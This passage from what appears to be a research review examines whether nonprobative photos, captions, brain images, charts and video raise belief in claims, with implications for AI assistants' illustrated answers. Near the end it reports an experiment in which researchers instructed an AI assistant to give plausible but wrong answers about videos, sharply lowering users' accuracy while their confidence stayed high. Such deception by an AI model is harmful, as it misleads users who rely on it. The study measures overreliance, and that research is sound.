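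Another possible explanation is that participants guessed what the researchers wanted. Only people who see claims both with and without photos are likely to guess this, so it would also explain why the effect vanished in Experiments 7 and 8. Newman and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this explanation. First, they had told participants that the study was about visual and verbal learning. Second, people who realise that something irrelevant is making a claim feel easy to process usually correct for it, which would work against the effect. Third, photos in the 2012 experiments swayed judgments about unfamiliar subjects but not familiar ones, and people trying to please a researcher would presumably have responded to the photos in both cases. These arguments are reasonable, but none is a direct test.

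Low power is also a poor explanation for why the whole effect disappeared in Experiments 7 and 8, though they could have missed a smaller one. King-Nyberg points out that the experiments may have been too weak to detect the effect because they compared separate groups of people. The width of the confidence interval implies that together they had about a 94% chance of detecting a shift of 0.16, the size of the effect in Experiments 1 to 3, and about a 60% chance of detecting a shift of 0.10. The upper end of the interval is 0.07, so the results are compatible with a rise of up to about three percentage points.

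Experiments 5 and 6 used the same claims as Experiments 7 and 8, but the gap between their results (0.17 and −0.02) is about three times its standard error. This is fairly strong evidence that the design matters. Randomly assigning people to the two designs within one experiment would have given stronger evidence, because the groups may have differed in other ways.

Newman and colleagues also support the need for a contrast by citing earlier work in which repeated claims seemed truer only to people who saw repeated and new claims together. But King-Nyberg found a large repetition effect between people who judged only repeated claims and people who judged only new ones, so ease of thinking does not always need a contrast to affect belief. Perhaps recognising a claim read ten minutes earlier is a strong enough signal without any comparison. The evidence that the photo effect needs a contrast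 comes mainly from the photo experiments themselves.

### When the photo shows the wrong thing

A photo related to a claim can still make that claim harder to process. Zhang and colleagues used this to test whether photos raise belief through fluency, by making claims easier to process, or because people trust photographs. They wrote claims comparing how much the prices of two commodities would have risen in three months' time, such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than roses". Earlier research on comparisons suggests that people think first about the subject, shrimp, and then check it against roses, so a photo of shrimp should help with the first step and a photo of roses should interfere with it. If people merely trust photographs, or search them for support, both photos should raise belief.

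The researchers ran two online experiments with about 600 people each. Everyone judged 12 claims, each about a pair of commodities. Four claims came with a photo of the subject, four with a photo of the other commodity and four with no photo. Half the people judged claims about familiar commodities that are easy to picture, and the rest judged claims about unfamiliar ones such as betel and leghorn. The researchers also reversed the order of each pair for some participants, so that every commodity appeared both as the subject and as the other item.

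In the first experiment, people called 53% of the claims shown without a photo true. A photo of the subject raised this to 58%, and a photo of the other item lowered it to 48%. With unfamiliar commodities, photos of the subject raised belief by nine percentage points, and photos of the other item had no clear effect. With familiar commodities, photos of the subject had almost no effect, and photos of the other item lowered belief by eight points.

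The photos in that experiment had labels naming the commodity, which might have caused part of the effect. Zhang and colleagues removed the labels for the second experiment and found the same pattern, with a rise of seven points and a fall of five. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar commodities was not statistically significant every time, but it was for both kinds of photo when the researchers pooled the two experiments.

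This is a problem for the idea that any related photo counts as support. Another possible explanation is that a photo makes a commodity seem more important, and that people expect important things to rise in price. A photo of shrimp would then raise belief that shrimp will have increased more than roses, and a photo of roses would lower it, even if fluency had no effect. Every claim in these experiments was about a larger *increase*, so the two explanations predict the same direction. Testing claims that shrimp will have increased *less* than roses would distinguish them. A photo of shrimp should still raise belief if it works through fluency, but should lower it if it makes shrimp seem important.

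Zhang and colleagues reply that importance doesn't explain why familiarity mattered, and one part of their data makes this reply quite persuasive. A photo should add the most importance to something people barely know, so photos of the other item should have done the most damage with unfamiliar commodities, but the damage occurred with familiar ones. Fluency can explain this, because a photo of roses disrupts an easy thought about shrimp more noticeably than it disrupts a difficult thought about betel.

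A few words describing a celebrity can raise belief much as a photo does, which is a further problem for the idea that photos raise belief because people trust them. That trust may still contribute when a photo looks like a record of the event in the claim, but these experiments used pictures of objects and people, so they provide little evidence about that.

King-Nyberg suggests that a photo may also lower belief when people notice that it clashes with the claim. Belief in the earlier claim that a sea urchin's mouth is on its top fell when a photo came with it. Someone who sees a sea urchin from above, with no mouth in view, might well reject that claim. Such a photo would be slightly probative, or at least people would treat it that way, and those who searched it would find reasons to doubt the claim rather than believe it.

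If a clash makes people stop and think, photos that lower belief should also slow them down. King-Nyberg found no relation across the 56 claims between the extra time people took with a photo and its effect on their belief. A clash is still a plausible guess at why some photos lower belief, and an evaluator could check it by asking people what they see in a photo before testing the photo's effect.

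### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Zhang and colleagues' results fit a pattern already seen with celebrities, in which photos had more effect for obscure names than for well-known ones. Abed, Fenn and Pezdek extended it to people's own acquaintances in *Photographs elevate truth judgments about less well-known people* (2017). According to King-Nyberg, they showed participants descriptions of someone's personality, with or without a photo of that person. Photos influenced belief more when participants knew the person less well than when the description was of a close friend or of the participants themselves.

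There are two possible reasons for this. People who know a subject well may already know whether the claim is true, so a photo has nothing to change. Or they may not know, but can picture the subject without a photo. Most of the evidence can't be used to separate these explanations, because someone judging a description of a friend can both tell whether it is true and picture the friend. The price claims are more useful because nobody knows whether shrimp or roses will rise more in price over the next three months, yet photos of familiar subjects still had almost no effect. Being able to picture the subject therefore seems to matter in its own right, as fluency predicts.

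King-Nyberg found that people who believed fewer of the plain claims tended to show larger photo effects, with a correlation of −.43, and took this as a sign that photos have more room to persuade sceptical people. The correlation is misleading because the photo effect is the share of claims a person believes with photos minus the share believed without them. Anyone who happens to accept few plain claims will therefore tend to show a large effect, even if photos influence everyone equally.

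The size of this artefact is easy to work out. If the two shares vary equally between people and have a correlation of r, the correlation between the plain share and the photo effect must be

−√((1 − r) / 2).

King-Nyberg reports an r of .39 in the standard procedure and .75 in the delayed one, which give expected correlations of −.55 and −.35. The observed correlation of −.43, from both procedures together, falls between them, so it is no evidence that sceptical people are easier to sway.

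### Good news and bad news

The price claims came from earlier experiments on whether photos affect beliefs about the future. Newman, Azad and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence that photos promote rosiness for claims about the future*, asked people about commodities such as manganese, benzene and thyme. One group judged whether each commodity's price was likely to have risen three months later, and another judged whether it was likely to have fallen. Half the commodities came with a photo.

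In the first two experiments, with 157 students in New Zealand and Canada, photos raised the share of "true" answers by five to seven percentage points overall. The effect first differed by type of claim in the third experiment, with 184 people online, where photos added eight percentage points to belief in claims of a price increase but made no difference to belief in claims of a decrease. The researchers suspected that people regard a price increase as good news. In a separate test, people rated claims of an increase more positively, on average, than another group rated claims of a decrease. Photos also raised belief in claims about making a profit on the commodity, but not in claims about making a loss.

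In two final experiments, some people judged whether the commodity would be worth more, or less, in three months, and others judged whether it had been worth more, or less, three months ago. In the pooled results, photos added ten points to the belief that it would be worth more, but only one point to the belief that it would be worth less. They added seven points to the belief that it had been worth more and six to the belief that it had been worth less.

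This is further evidence against the explanation that people believe claims with photos because they trust photographs, since that trust should raise belief in a fall as much as in a rise. When asked how the photos had influenced them, 52% of the New Zealand students said the photos helped them understand what the commodity was, 10% said they helped them imagine it, and only 10% said they made the claim more credible. People's reports about what sways them are weak evidence, but these also count against that explanation.

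Fluency alone doesn't explain the difference either, because a photo of manganese should make a fall in its price as easy to imagine as a rise. Newman and colleagues propose that people expect the future to turn out well and use photos to confirm that expectation. They also considered whether ease itself feels pleasant and so favours good news of every kind, but the results for past prices seemed to count against this. The question is still open, because in a doctoral thesis they cite (Cardwell, 2015), photos did favour good news about the past when the claims were more concrete. There, photos raised belief that a wine had received a high rating but not a low one.

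A photo might also make a commodity seem valuable. Newman and colleagues reject this explanation because photos should then have reduced belief in claims of a price fall, and mostly they did not. Their argument works only if photos affect belief in no other way. Suppose that photos raise belief in every claim by 5.5 points and also make people expect higher prices, which adds 4.5 points to claims of a rise and takes 4.5 from claims of a fall. Belief would then increase by ten points for rises and one point for falls, as in the pooled results. In the experiment on profit and loss, photos did lower belief in the negative claims, by three points. The results for past prices don't settle the question, because a photo might make a commodity seem likely to gain value without affecting what people think it was worth before.

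A photo beside a forecast seems more likely to encourage belief in a favourable outcome than in an unfavourable one. For someone judging a photo, this pattern matters more than the disagreement about its causes. The evidence so far comes from commodity prices, so the pattern may not hold for a medical prognosis.

### Conditions that change the effect

The results favour fluency as the explanation, with some role for people's search for evidence that confirms what they already expect. Newman co-authored the celebrity, trivia and price experiments and the work on comparisons, so the results are less independent than you might expect from the number of experiments. The firmness ratings below take this into account. They concern quick judgments about short claims, and most combinations of conditions are untested.

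| Condition | Effect of a nonprobative photo | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The photo shows the claim's subject, people are unsure of the answer, and other claims have no photo | Raises belief slightly on average | Fairly firm. Preregistered experiments support it, but some experiments found nothing and individual photos vary |
| The subject is unfamiliar or hard to picture | Raises belief more | Fairly firm. The pattern recurs with celebrities, acquaintances and commodities, though direct tests are sometimes borderline |
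| Photos are rare | Raises belief more | Tentative. It rests on one conference abstract |
| The subject is familiar or easy to picture | Little or no effect | Fairly firm, on the same evidence as for unfamiliar subjects |
| Every claim has a related photo | No effect found | Moderate. Two experiments by one team agree, but could have missed a rise of up to three points |
| The claim forecasts an unfavourable outcome | Little or no effect | Moderate for commodity prices, unknown elsewhere |
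| The photo is unrelated, and other photos are related | No effect found | Moderate. Four experiments by one team agree |
| All the photos are unrelated, and other claims have none | Lowers belief slightly | Tentative. Two experiments gave borderline results |
| The claim compares two things, the subject is easy to picture, and the photo shows the other thing | Lowers belief by five to eight points | Moderate. Two large experiments agree, but both concern future prices |
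| Something in the photo seems to contradict the claim | May lower belief | Speculative. The idea came from looking at claims that had already shown a reversal |

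## Judging captions, charts and news pictures

Most of the photo experiments paired a one-sentence claim with a picture of an object or a person. An AI assistant's illustrated answer is usually several paragraphs long and can also contain a caption, a bar chart or a medical scan. If photos raise belief by making a claim easier to think about, a few descriptive words should also raise it, and a technical picture that means nothing to a layperson should have little effect.

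### Words in place of photos

Newman and colleagues compared photos with written descriptions in Experiment 2 of their 2012 paper. For each celebrity photo, two people noted the celebrity's ethnicity, sex, hair and general occupation, and one object connected with the job. John Key, for example, was described as a white male political leader with short, straight brown hair, and the object was a podium. Then 54 students in Canada judged whether celebrities, most of them obscure, were alive or dead. Half the students saw photos with some of the names, and the other half saw the written descriptions instead.

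The extra material made students more likely to answer "true", whether the claim was "alive" or "dead". On the scale used for the other 2012 experiments, the effect is a d of about 0.44. It did not differ significantly between photos and descriptions, but only about 27 students saw each format, so the comparison is rough. Even if photos had twice the effect of words, the difference would not reach significance in about four out of five experiments of this size. Words alone can therefore produce the effect, though perhaps a weaker one.

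The descriptions closely resemble alternative text, which screen readers read aloud to people who cannot see a picture. Blind users may therefore get some of the same push towards believing an illustrated answer, even if its alternative text is accurate and neutral. Removing a photo but keeping the sentence that describes it may not remove the influence either. Both points are inferences from an experiment in which students read descriptions of celebrities. No student saw a photo together with its description, so the experiment can't show whether a photo with a caption sways people more than one without.

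### What a caption adds to a photo

Captions that only name what is in the picture probably add little to the photo's effect. In the experiments on commodity prices, photos produced the same pattern of belief with or without labels such as "shrimp".

A caption that repeats the answer's claim is more worrying. If the thermometer photo is captioned "Magnesium, the liquid metal in a thermometer", the reader meets the false claim twice, and repetition usually raises belief more than a photo does. In most repetition experiments, though, people read many other statements before they see a claim again. A caption close to the original sentence may have less effect, because readers can easily see that it is the same claim.

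A caption can also make a picture that proves nothing look like proof. The trial consultant Jason Barnes gives an example in The Jury Expert, a publication about trials. A lawyer claims that the defendant agreed to a deal over the telephone, and shows the jury a photo of two men shaking hands. The men could be anyone, but if a caption named them as the two parties, the photo would seem to record the agreement. Barnes advises the other side to point out that no handshake took place.

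How much a captioned photo proves depends on how often such captions are wrong. In an invented example, an assistant can find a photo with a fitting caption for six in ten true claims and, because some photos are mislabelled, for two in ten false ones. Finding one then triples the odds that the claim is true, which raises a reader's confidence from 70% to 87.5%, as in the earlier example. If mislabelling is twice as common, so that the assistant finds a photo for four in ten false claims, the odds rise by only half and the reader's confidence should rise to only about 78%. The photo looks the same in both cases, so the reader can't tell from it how far to trust the caption.

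A real photo with a false description can mislead, as in much of the COVID-19 misinformation described earlier. A real photo can also give a slanted view of an event, according to *Misinformed by images*, a review of research on pictures and belief (Newman and Schwarz, 2024).

The descriptions in Experiment 2 and the labels in the price experiments were accurate, so those experiments did not measure how readily people believe a false caption. Research on doctored photos gives some idea of the risk. The Jury Expert describes an experiment in which a fabricated picture of Barack Obama shaking hands with Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, the former Iranian president, led people to remember seeing the event on the news, although it never happened. A genuine photo of a different handshake, with a false caption, might well have the same effect if viewers didn't recognise the people in it.

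### Brain images

The best-known claim about scientific pictures comes from *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2007). In the first experiment, 156 students each read three invented news articles about brain-scan studies, each about 300 words long. One article came with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. The reasoning in all three was faulty. One, for example, concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe.

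Students rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that the scientific reasoning in the articles made sense. They gave the highest ratings to articles with a brain image. Bar graphs made no difference to these ratings, although students thought articles with either kind of picture were better written than articles without one.

In the second experiment, 128 students rated the reasoning more highly with a brain image than with a coloured map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. McCabe and Castel treated this difference as significant, but by the usual standard it is significant only in a one-sided test (t = 1.85). The third experiment used a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". The 108 students who read it agreed more with its conclusion, that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector, when it came with a brain image. The effect sizes in the three experiments were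 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40.

The students may have been right to give weight to the images. McCabe and Castel considered the pictures redundant because the text contained the same information. According to Vice's *The seductive allure of neuroskepticism*, Farah and Hook objected that a scan offers more evidence than a bar graph because it better shows where brain activity occurs. That objection does little to justify trusting the television article, at least, because a scan can't show that watching television improves anyone's arithmetic, however precisely it locates the activity.

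The finding has not held up well. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, report that they wanted to build on it but had trouble reproducing it. They then repeated the third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with 1,971 people in total. Each person read the BBC article with or without the brain image. In five of the experiments, the article included experts' criticism of its claims, because the original data showed a larger effect when that criticism was present.

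Only one of the ten experiments found a significant difference, and only just (p = .048, with 68 people). When Michael and colleagues combined their results with the original ones, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 originally. People's ratings typically varied by about 0.6 points, so 0.07 corresponds to a d of roughly 0.1.

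Other studies have also found little effect. Gruber and Dickerson (2012), in *Persuasive images in popular science*, gave each of 183 students a news article with one of four images, and found no significant differences in how the students evaluated it. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, observed a bias towards brain images when people could compare them with other graphics of neurological data, but concluded that the bias may be limited to certain contexts. Michael and colleagues didn't repeat McCabe and Castel's first experiment, in which students could make such comparisons. Their replications are therefore evidence against brain images influencing people who read a single article, but weaker evidence about people who read several with different pictures.

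Michael and colleagues suggest that a brain image may help a layperson no more than an inkblot would, because someone who doesn't know where the frontal lobes are or what the colours mean won't find the article easier to understand. Their suggestion fits the fluency explanation of the photo effect, but they made it after seeing the results.

Scientific wording seems to be more persuasive than the brain image. Michael and colleagues also ran five experiments, with 797 people, on bad explanations of scientific phenomena. Across these experiments and an earlier study, adding neuroscience language raised people's satisfaction with the explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. That is nearly 7% of the scale, compared with a little over 2% for the brain image. According to the review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, follow-up work found that the effect did not depend on jargon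 or the length of the explanation.

The two results aren't directly comparable because the BBC article already contained neuroscience language, which may have persuaded readers and left little for the image to add. Even so, an evaluator who looks only at an assistant's pictures could miss something more influential in its text.

### Bar charts

A chart of the data behind a claim gives evidence about whether the claim is true. If people believe the claim more after seeing the chart, its scientific appearance may have swayed them, or it may have helped them understand the numbers better.

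Tal and Wansink (2014), in *Blinded with science*, argued that the appearance was responsible. They told people about a drug that cut the share who caught a cold from 87% to 47%, and showed some of them a bar chart of these two numbers. In this experiment, 28 of the 29 people who saw the chart said that the drug really reduced illness, compared with 21 of the 31 who did not see it, according to a replication study, *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2017). A second experiment, with 56 people and a smaller drug effect, also found that the chart raised belief.

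Tal and Wansink tried to rule out better understanding as the explanation. In the second experiment, they asked people about half an hour later by what percentage the drug had reduced illness, and people with and without the chart did about equally well. Dragicevic and Jansen object that recalling a number is different from understanding it. They also calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference in correct answers, which ran from 17 percentage points in favour of the text alone to 30 in favour of the chart. That interval is too wide to show that the chart made no difference.

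Dragicevic and Jansen ran four replications with 623 people and added a better test of understanding. They asked people to imagine 20 patients who would all catch a cold without the drug, and to estimate how many would still catch one with it. Based on the figures in the first experiment, the best answer is 11.

The persuasive effect did not appear in any of the four experiments. In the first, 87% of people with the chart and 90% without it said the drug worked. The second and third also gave no evidence that the chart raised belief, and in the fourth, with 160 people in the United States, the chart lowered it. Dragicevic and Jansen couldn't explain this reversal, but wondered whether the word "Control" on one of the bars had reminded people that the numbers came from a clinical trial and should be treated with caution. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists no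 other replication of Tal and Wansink's study in its online atlas.

The chart seemed to help people understand the numbers slightly. In the first experiment, the typical error in their estimates was 35% smaller with the chart. But the text in that experiment spelled out all its numbers in words, so the chart may have helped only by showing them as numerals. In the other three experiments, the text-only version also included numerals. Errors there were 3% to 22% smaller with the chart, and none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

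These results concern a chart with two bars, but charts with more data can be persuasive. Dragicevic and Jansen cite earlier work in which charts persuaded people more than tables did, except for those who already opposed the conclusion. That work did not establish whether people responded to the information or to the look of the charts. A rise in belief therefore doesn't by itself show that an assistant's chart misleads. An evaluator also has to check whether people understood the data better.

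### Pictures in articles that correct myths

An assistant often has to explain why a user's belief is wrong. Kessler and Bachmann (2022), in *Debunking health myths on the internet*, tested whether pictures help. They surveyed 700 internet users who matched the German population in age, sex and education. People who believed a myth, such as the idea that cracking your fingers causes arthritis, read an article of about 310 words refuting it. The article came with a diagram, an X-ray or similar technical image, a photo of an expert, or no picture.

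Belief in the myths fell by about one point on a five-point scale, with or without a picture. Averaged over the four myths, the fall was 1.04 points with no picture, 1.04 with a diagram, 1.00 with a technical image and 1.11 with an expert's photo. The type of picture made no significant difference, and it didn't affect how credible people found the article. People who found the article more credible changed their minds more.

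These articles resemble an assistant's answers more closely than trivia claims do. They contained three arguments, a scientific study and an expert's opinion, which gave readers plenty of information besides the picture. But each person read at most two articles, so they had little chance to compare ones with and without pictures.

Pictures might still help people remember a correction. Pulm and colleagues found no truthiness effect, but people in their study were better at telling true statements from false ones when the researchers' feedback on those statements had come with photos. This result comes from a single experiment with short trivia statements. If it holds up, a photo could be useful beside a correction even if it doesn't affect belief at first.

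### Headlines and social media posts

Evidence on news pictures is mixed. In *Pictures and repeated exposure increase perceived accuracy of news headlines* (Smelter and Calvillo, 2020), 659 people across four experiments rated the accuracy of true and false headlines. They gave higher ratings to headlines that came with pictures and to headlines they had seen before. Both effects were similar for true and false headlines, so the pictures apparently made people more likely to believe headlines but no better at telling which were true.

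The null results in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, mentioned earlier, suggest otherwise. In the first two experiments, students in Oslo saw some statements with a named expert source, such as the University of Oslo, some with a named layperson in an unrelated job, and some with no source. In the third, students in Mannheim saw German news headlines laid out like Facebook posts, with the name and logo of a real news outlet, those of an invented one, or neither.

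In all three experiments, each person saw items with and without pictures. The table shows how much each feature raised the average truth rating, on a scale from 1 to 6. The last column compares an expert source or a real news outlet with no source.

| Experiment | People | Picture | Repetition | Credible source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, statements | 87 | 0.02 | Not tested | 0.30 |
| 2, statements | 91 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
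| 3, simulated posts | 64 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of the three picture effects was significant, but all were positive. The test statistics imply a d below 0.11 in each of the first two experiments and about 0.14 in the third. The pooled d is at most 0.12, and its 95% confidence interval reaches no higher than about 0.25. Together, the three experiments are hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.3 but are only weak evidence against an effect of 0.2.

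The Oslo and Mannheim researchers suggest that stronger cues, such as the source, may have overshadowed the pictures. If so, pictures should have mattered more for items without a source, but the researchers found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Their explanation could still be right if seeing sources on some items led people to look for them throughout the task and pay little attention to anything else.

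Another possibility is that the researchers chose their pictures too carefully. For the simulated posts, they asked a separate group whether each picture gave any information about the headline's truth, and used only pictures that seemed to give little. Ordinary news photos often seem to show the event in the headline, and readers may treat them as evidence. Realistic pictures that seem to prove a headline can be more persuasive, as *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* reports for false headlines with AI-generated pictures.

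In the simulated posts, the name and logo of a real news outlet raised ratings about eight times as much as a picture did. An invented outlet made no significant difference compared with no source. Someone judging an illustrated answer should therefore look at the source shown next to a picture as well as the picture itself.

### Which formats have replicated support

Related photos beside short claims are the only kind of picture that repeated experiments have found to increase belief. Experiments on news pictures have produced one set of positive results and one set of null results. The evidence that descriptions work like photos comes from one small experiment with celebrities. The evidence on neuroscience wording is firmer, but it shows only that such wording makes bad explanations more satisfying.

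The early findings on brain images and two-bar charts failed to replicate in larger studies. Each person in those studies saw only one version of one text, and ordinary photos have no detectable effect under that condition either. A user who asks an assistant a single question is in much the same position. But the studies are a poor guide to what people will believe when they read many answers, only some of which have charts or scans.

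## Judging video

Someone who watches a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders arguing for free public college may believe that Sanders really said this. The clip may also persuade them that college should be free, and months later they may remember Sanders saying something that was not in it. Researchers often treat these outcomes as one, but a video can have a clear effect on one and hardly any on another. The first outcome, believing that something happened, matters most for an assistant's factual answers.

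### Video compared with text

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two preregistered experiments with 7,609 Americans that measured belief and persuasion separately. One experiment used 48 political advertisements and the other 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. Each person was given three or four messages and, for each one, was randomly assigned to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or receive no new information.

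People who had watched or read a message then rated, on a five-point scale, whether the event in it had really happened, for example whether Sanders had said that public college should be free. Everyone rated how much they agreed with the message. The table shows how much higher the ratings were with video than with the transcript, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

| Outcome | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
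|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | 0.26 (0.23 to 0.30) | 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33) |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.16) |
| Willingness to share it | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.10) | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) |

Video's advantage over text was much larger for belief than for persuasion. Compared with no message, the transcript raised agreement by 0.07 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.14 for the COVID-19 clips, and switching from text to video added about as much again.

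These figures use a different scale from the d of 0.2 for photos, which depends on how much the photo effect varies between people. Wittenberg and colleagues instead divided by the variation in single ratings. To put the photo effect on a similar scale, we can divide it by the standard deviation of a single true/false answer, which is 50 percentage points when people answer "true" about half the time. The typical photo effect of four points then becomes about 0.08. By this rough comparison, video raised belief about three times as much as a nonprobative photo does.

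But the videos were probative, because footage of Sanders speaking is evidence about what he said. As far as the researchers knew, every clip was also authentic, so people who believed more after watching were mostly right to do so. Trusting footage more than a transcript is sensible as long as footage is harder to fake, but a clip that an assistant generates from its own text deserves no extra trust. Wittenberg and colleagues did not test fabricated clips, so their results don't show how far people would believe one.

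They also point out that people in their experiments had to look at whatever message they received. Video might have more influence where people can scroll past messages, because it may attract more attention. But a transcript is a dull way to make an argument, and a well-written article might do better against video.

### Fabricated and AI-generated video

*Let's Get Reel* (2026) reports a more recent, preregistered experiment on foreign policy opinions that compared an AI-generated video, a long text, a long text with AI-generated images, and a short text. The video's effect on policy preferences was statistically indistinguishable from that of the long text alone and marginally weaker than that of the long text with images, although the researchers had expected the video to have the largest effect. All three long versions changed preferences more than the short text did, so the amount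 of detail may matter more than the medium. The experiment doesn't necessarily rule out a persuasive advantage for video as small as the one Wittenberg and colleagues found, and it leaves open whether AI-generated video makes people more likely to believe that an event happened.

*Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) came closer to answering that question in an experiment with 982 Americans. It used two invented news stories, one claiming that a missile had hit the missing Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 and the other that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy had agreed a peace deal. People saw a text version, one with an AI-generated still image or one with real footage taken out of context. The format made no difference to how credible people found the MH370 story, but they found the peace deal story more credible with real footage than as text.

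Hameleers and van der Meer suggest that real footage with a wrong description works best on polarising issues. They used only one story on each topic, so the cause could just as well be the particular footage they found. They collected their data in December 2023, so the results for AI images are out of date. The result for real footage is less dated, because anyone can still put the wrong description on a genuine video.

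A video can mislead people even when they rate it as low in credibility. *Beyond Credibility* reports an experiment in which 802 people saw a false message from a politician in one of several kinds of misleading video. One was a deepfake, a video in which AI has synthesised someone's face or voice, and another was a cruder edit. People rated both as low in credibility but still came away with a false belief. An evaluator who asks only whether a video seems credible could miss that effect.

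Earlier deepfake research provides little evidence on how video compares with text. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 papers from 2017 to April 2024. The findings were often inconclusive, and many of the experiments did not compare deepfakes with text or any other format.

### Video that is hard to watch

If videos are believable because they are easy to process, as photos seem to be, then a video that is harder to watch should be less convincing. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Seeing Believing?* with three preregistered experiments. They ran all three in 2023, so their results for synthetic video are also out of date.

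In the first experiment, which involved no AI, 333 people watched an actor explain virology for about two minutes. Some saw the original recording, and the others saw it with a ghosting filter, a semi-transparent copy that drifted ahead of the original and then behind it. The filter reduced the average rating of how easy the video was to process from 87 to 57, on a scale from 0 (difficult) to 100 (easy). Message credibility fell from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale.

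These two results fit the fluency explanation well, but suspicion could also explain them. Wegmann and colleagues chose the filter partly because they thought it would not seem deceptive, yet 126 of the 171 people who saw the filtered version said the video had been digitally altered, compared with 22 of the 162 who saw the original. Someone who suspects tampering has a reason to distrust a video even if it is easy to follow, so this experiment can't separate the effect of suspicion from the effect of the video being harder to follow.

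The credibility measure makes this worse. Each score is the average of three ratings, for how accurate, authentic and believable the message was. Suppose viewers rated the filtered video 1.2 points lower for authenticity, because it had obviously been edited, and didn't change the other two ratings. The average would fall by 0.4, the same drop the study found, even though they believed what the actor said about viruses as much as before.

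In the third experiment, 365 people watched a longer version of the same talk. Credibility was 6.18 for the original recording and 5.64 for a version with both a deepfake face and a synthetic voice. People found the two versions about equally easy to process and learned about as much from each, so credibility can fall without any measurable loss of fluency. But 54% thought the synthetic version had been altered, compared with 14% for the original. A deepfake face or a synthetic voice alone did not significantly lower credibility.

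The second experiment, with 355 people, did not support the fluency explanation either. A weaker ghosting filter significantly reduced credibility compared with a version that had a slight echo on the sound, but not compared with the original video. Wegmann and colleagues report finding no evidence that fluency was the cause.

That seems right, but it doesn't show that suspicion is the cause either. In all three experiments, people who thought a video had been altered rated it less credible, but some of them may have disliked the message first and then decided that the video was fake. The measure of fluency was also crude, a single slider that most people pushed towards one end or the other. A better test would make a video harder to watch for an innocent reason, such as a poor connection, and tell viewers why.

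### Remembering something that was not there

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) studied memory rather than belief, using AI tools that are now outdated. The researchers showed 200 people 24 photos, including news pictures and scenes from daily life. After playing Pac-Man for two minutes, each person saw a second set of visuals, which differed between four groups of 50. For some groups, the researchers had used AI to edit half the photos, for example by adding a military vehicle. They had also turned some sets into five-second clips with a video generator. They then asked people what they remembered from the *original* photos.

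The table shows how often people gave wrong answers about the 12 photos that had edited versions.

| Second set of visuals | False memories | Relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos (control) | 19% | 1 |
| AI-generated videos of the original photos | 24% | 1.25 |
| AI-edited photos | 31% | 1.67 |
| AI-generated videos of the edited photos | 39% | 2.05 |

People who saw videos of the edited photos were also more confident in their false memories, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5 in the control group.

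The doubling comes mostly from the editing. Editing the photos raised false memories by about 14 percentage points, averaged over still and moving versions. Turning the photos into video added about six points, averaged over edited and original photos. That is about two and a half times the standard error, so motion probably had some effect, but for the original photos alone the researchers reported no significant difference between videos and stills.

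The edits changed the details that people had to remember, so these results don't measure the influence of a nonprobative picture. If someone is trying to recall whether there were soldiers in a street, an authentic picture of that street with a military vehicle in it would be good evidence. The 2.05 figure therefore can't be used to predict what happens when an assistant puts a picture of a thermometer beside a claim about what is inside a thermometer.

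A false memory is also different from a false belief. The people in this experiment knew that the second set contained altered versions, and some may simply have confused the two sets. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* shows the difference more directly. Its participants watched doctored clips that seemed to prove they had performed actions they had not. A few hours later, the researchers told them the truth. Their belief in the actions fell considerably, but they still had mental images that felt much like memories. If an assistant corrects a misleading video, users may believe it less but still seem to remember the events it showed.

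### Asking an assistant about a video

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) had 917 people answer questions about short videos on the Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the Titan submersible. Some people had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that had access to the same videos. For some of the people with the assistant, the researchers instructed it to give plausible but wrong answers in the last of three rounds.

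When people had not watched the relevant part of the video, the assistant raised the accuracy of their answers by 27 to 35 percentage points if it was accurate. If it was deceptive, their accuracy fell to around 20%, which was 29 points lower than without AI for the shorter videos and 32 points lower for the longer ones. People's confidence hardly moved, staying near 4.5 out of 5 on average even when most of their answers were wrong.

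The deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by only five to nine points when people had watched the relevant part of the video. People chose whether to watch, so this loss may be smaller partly because those who watched were more careful. People rarely used the videos to check the assistant. Even in the deceptive round, they asked it and then watched the relevant part for only about 14% to 16% of the questions.

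Møller and colleagues varied the accuracy of the assistant's text and kept the videos the same. People could have used the videos to catch the assistant's mistakes. The experiment didn't compare answers with and without video, so its results can't show whether video makes an answer more convincing.

### Adding a video that proves nothing

No published experiment appears to have tested whether adding a nonprobative video to a written claim changes how much people believe it. Such an experiment could compare belief in the magnesium claim on its own with belief in the same claim shown beside a few seconds of thermometer footage.

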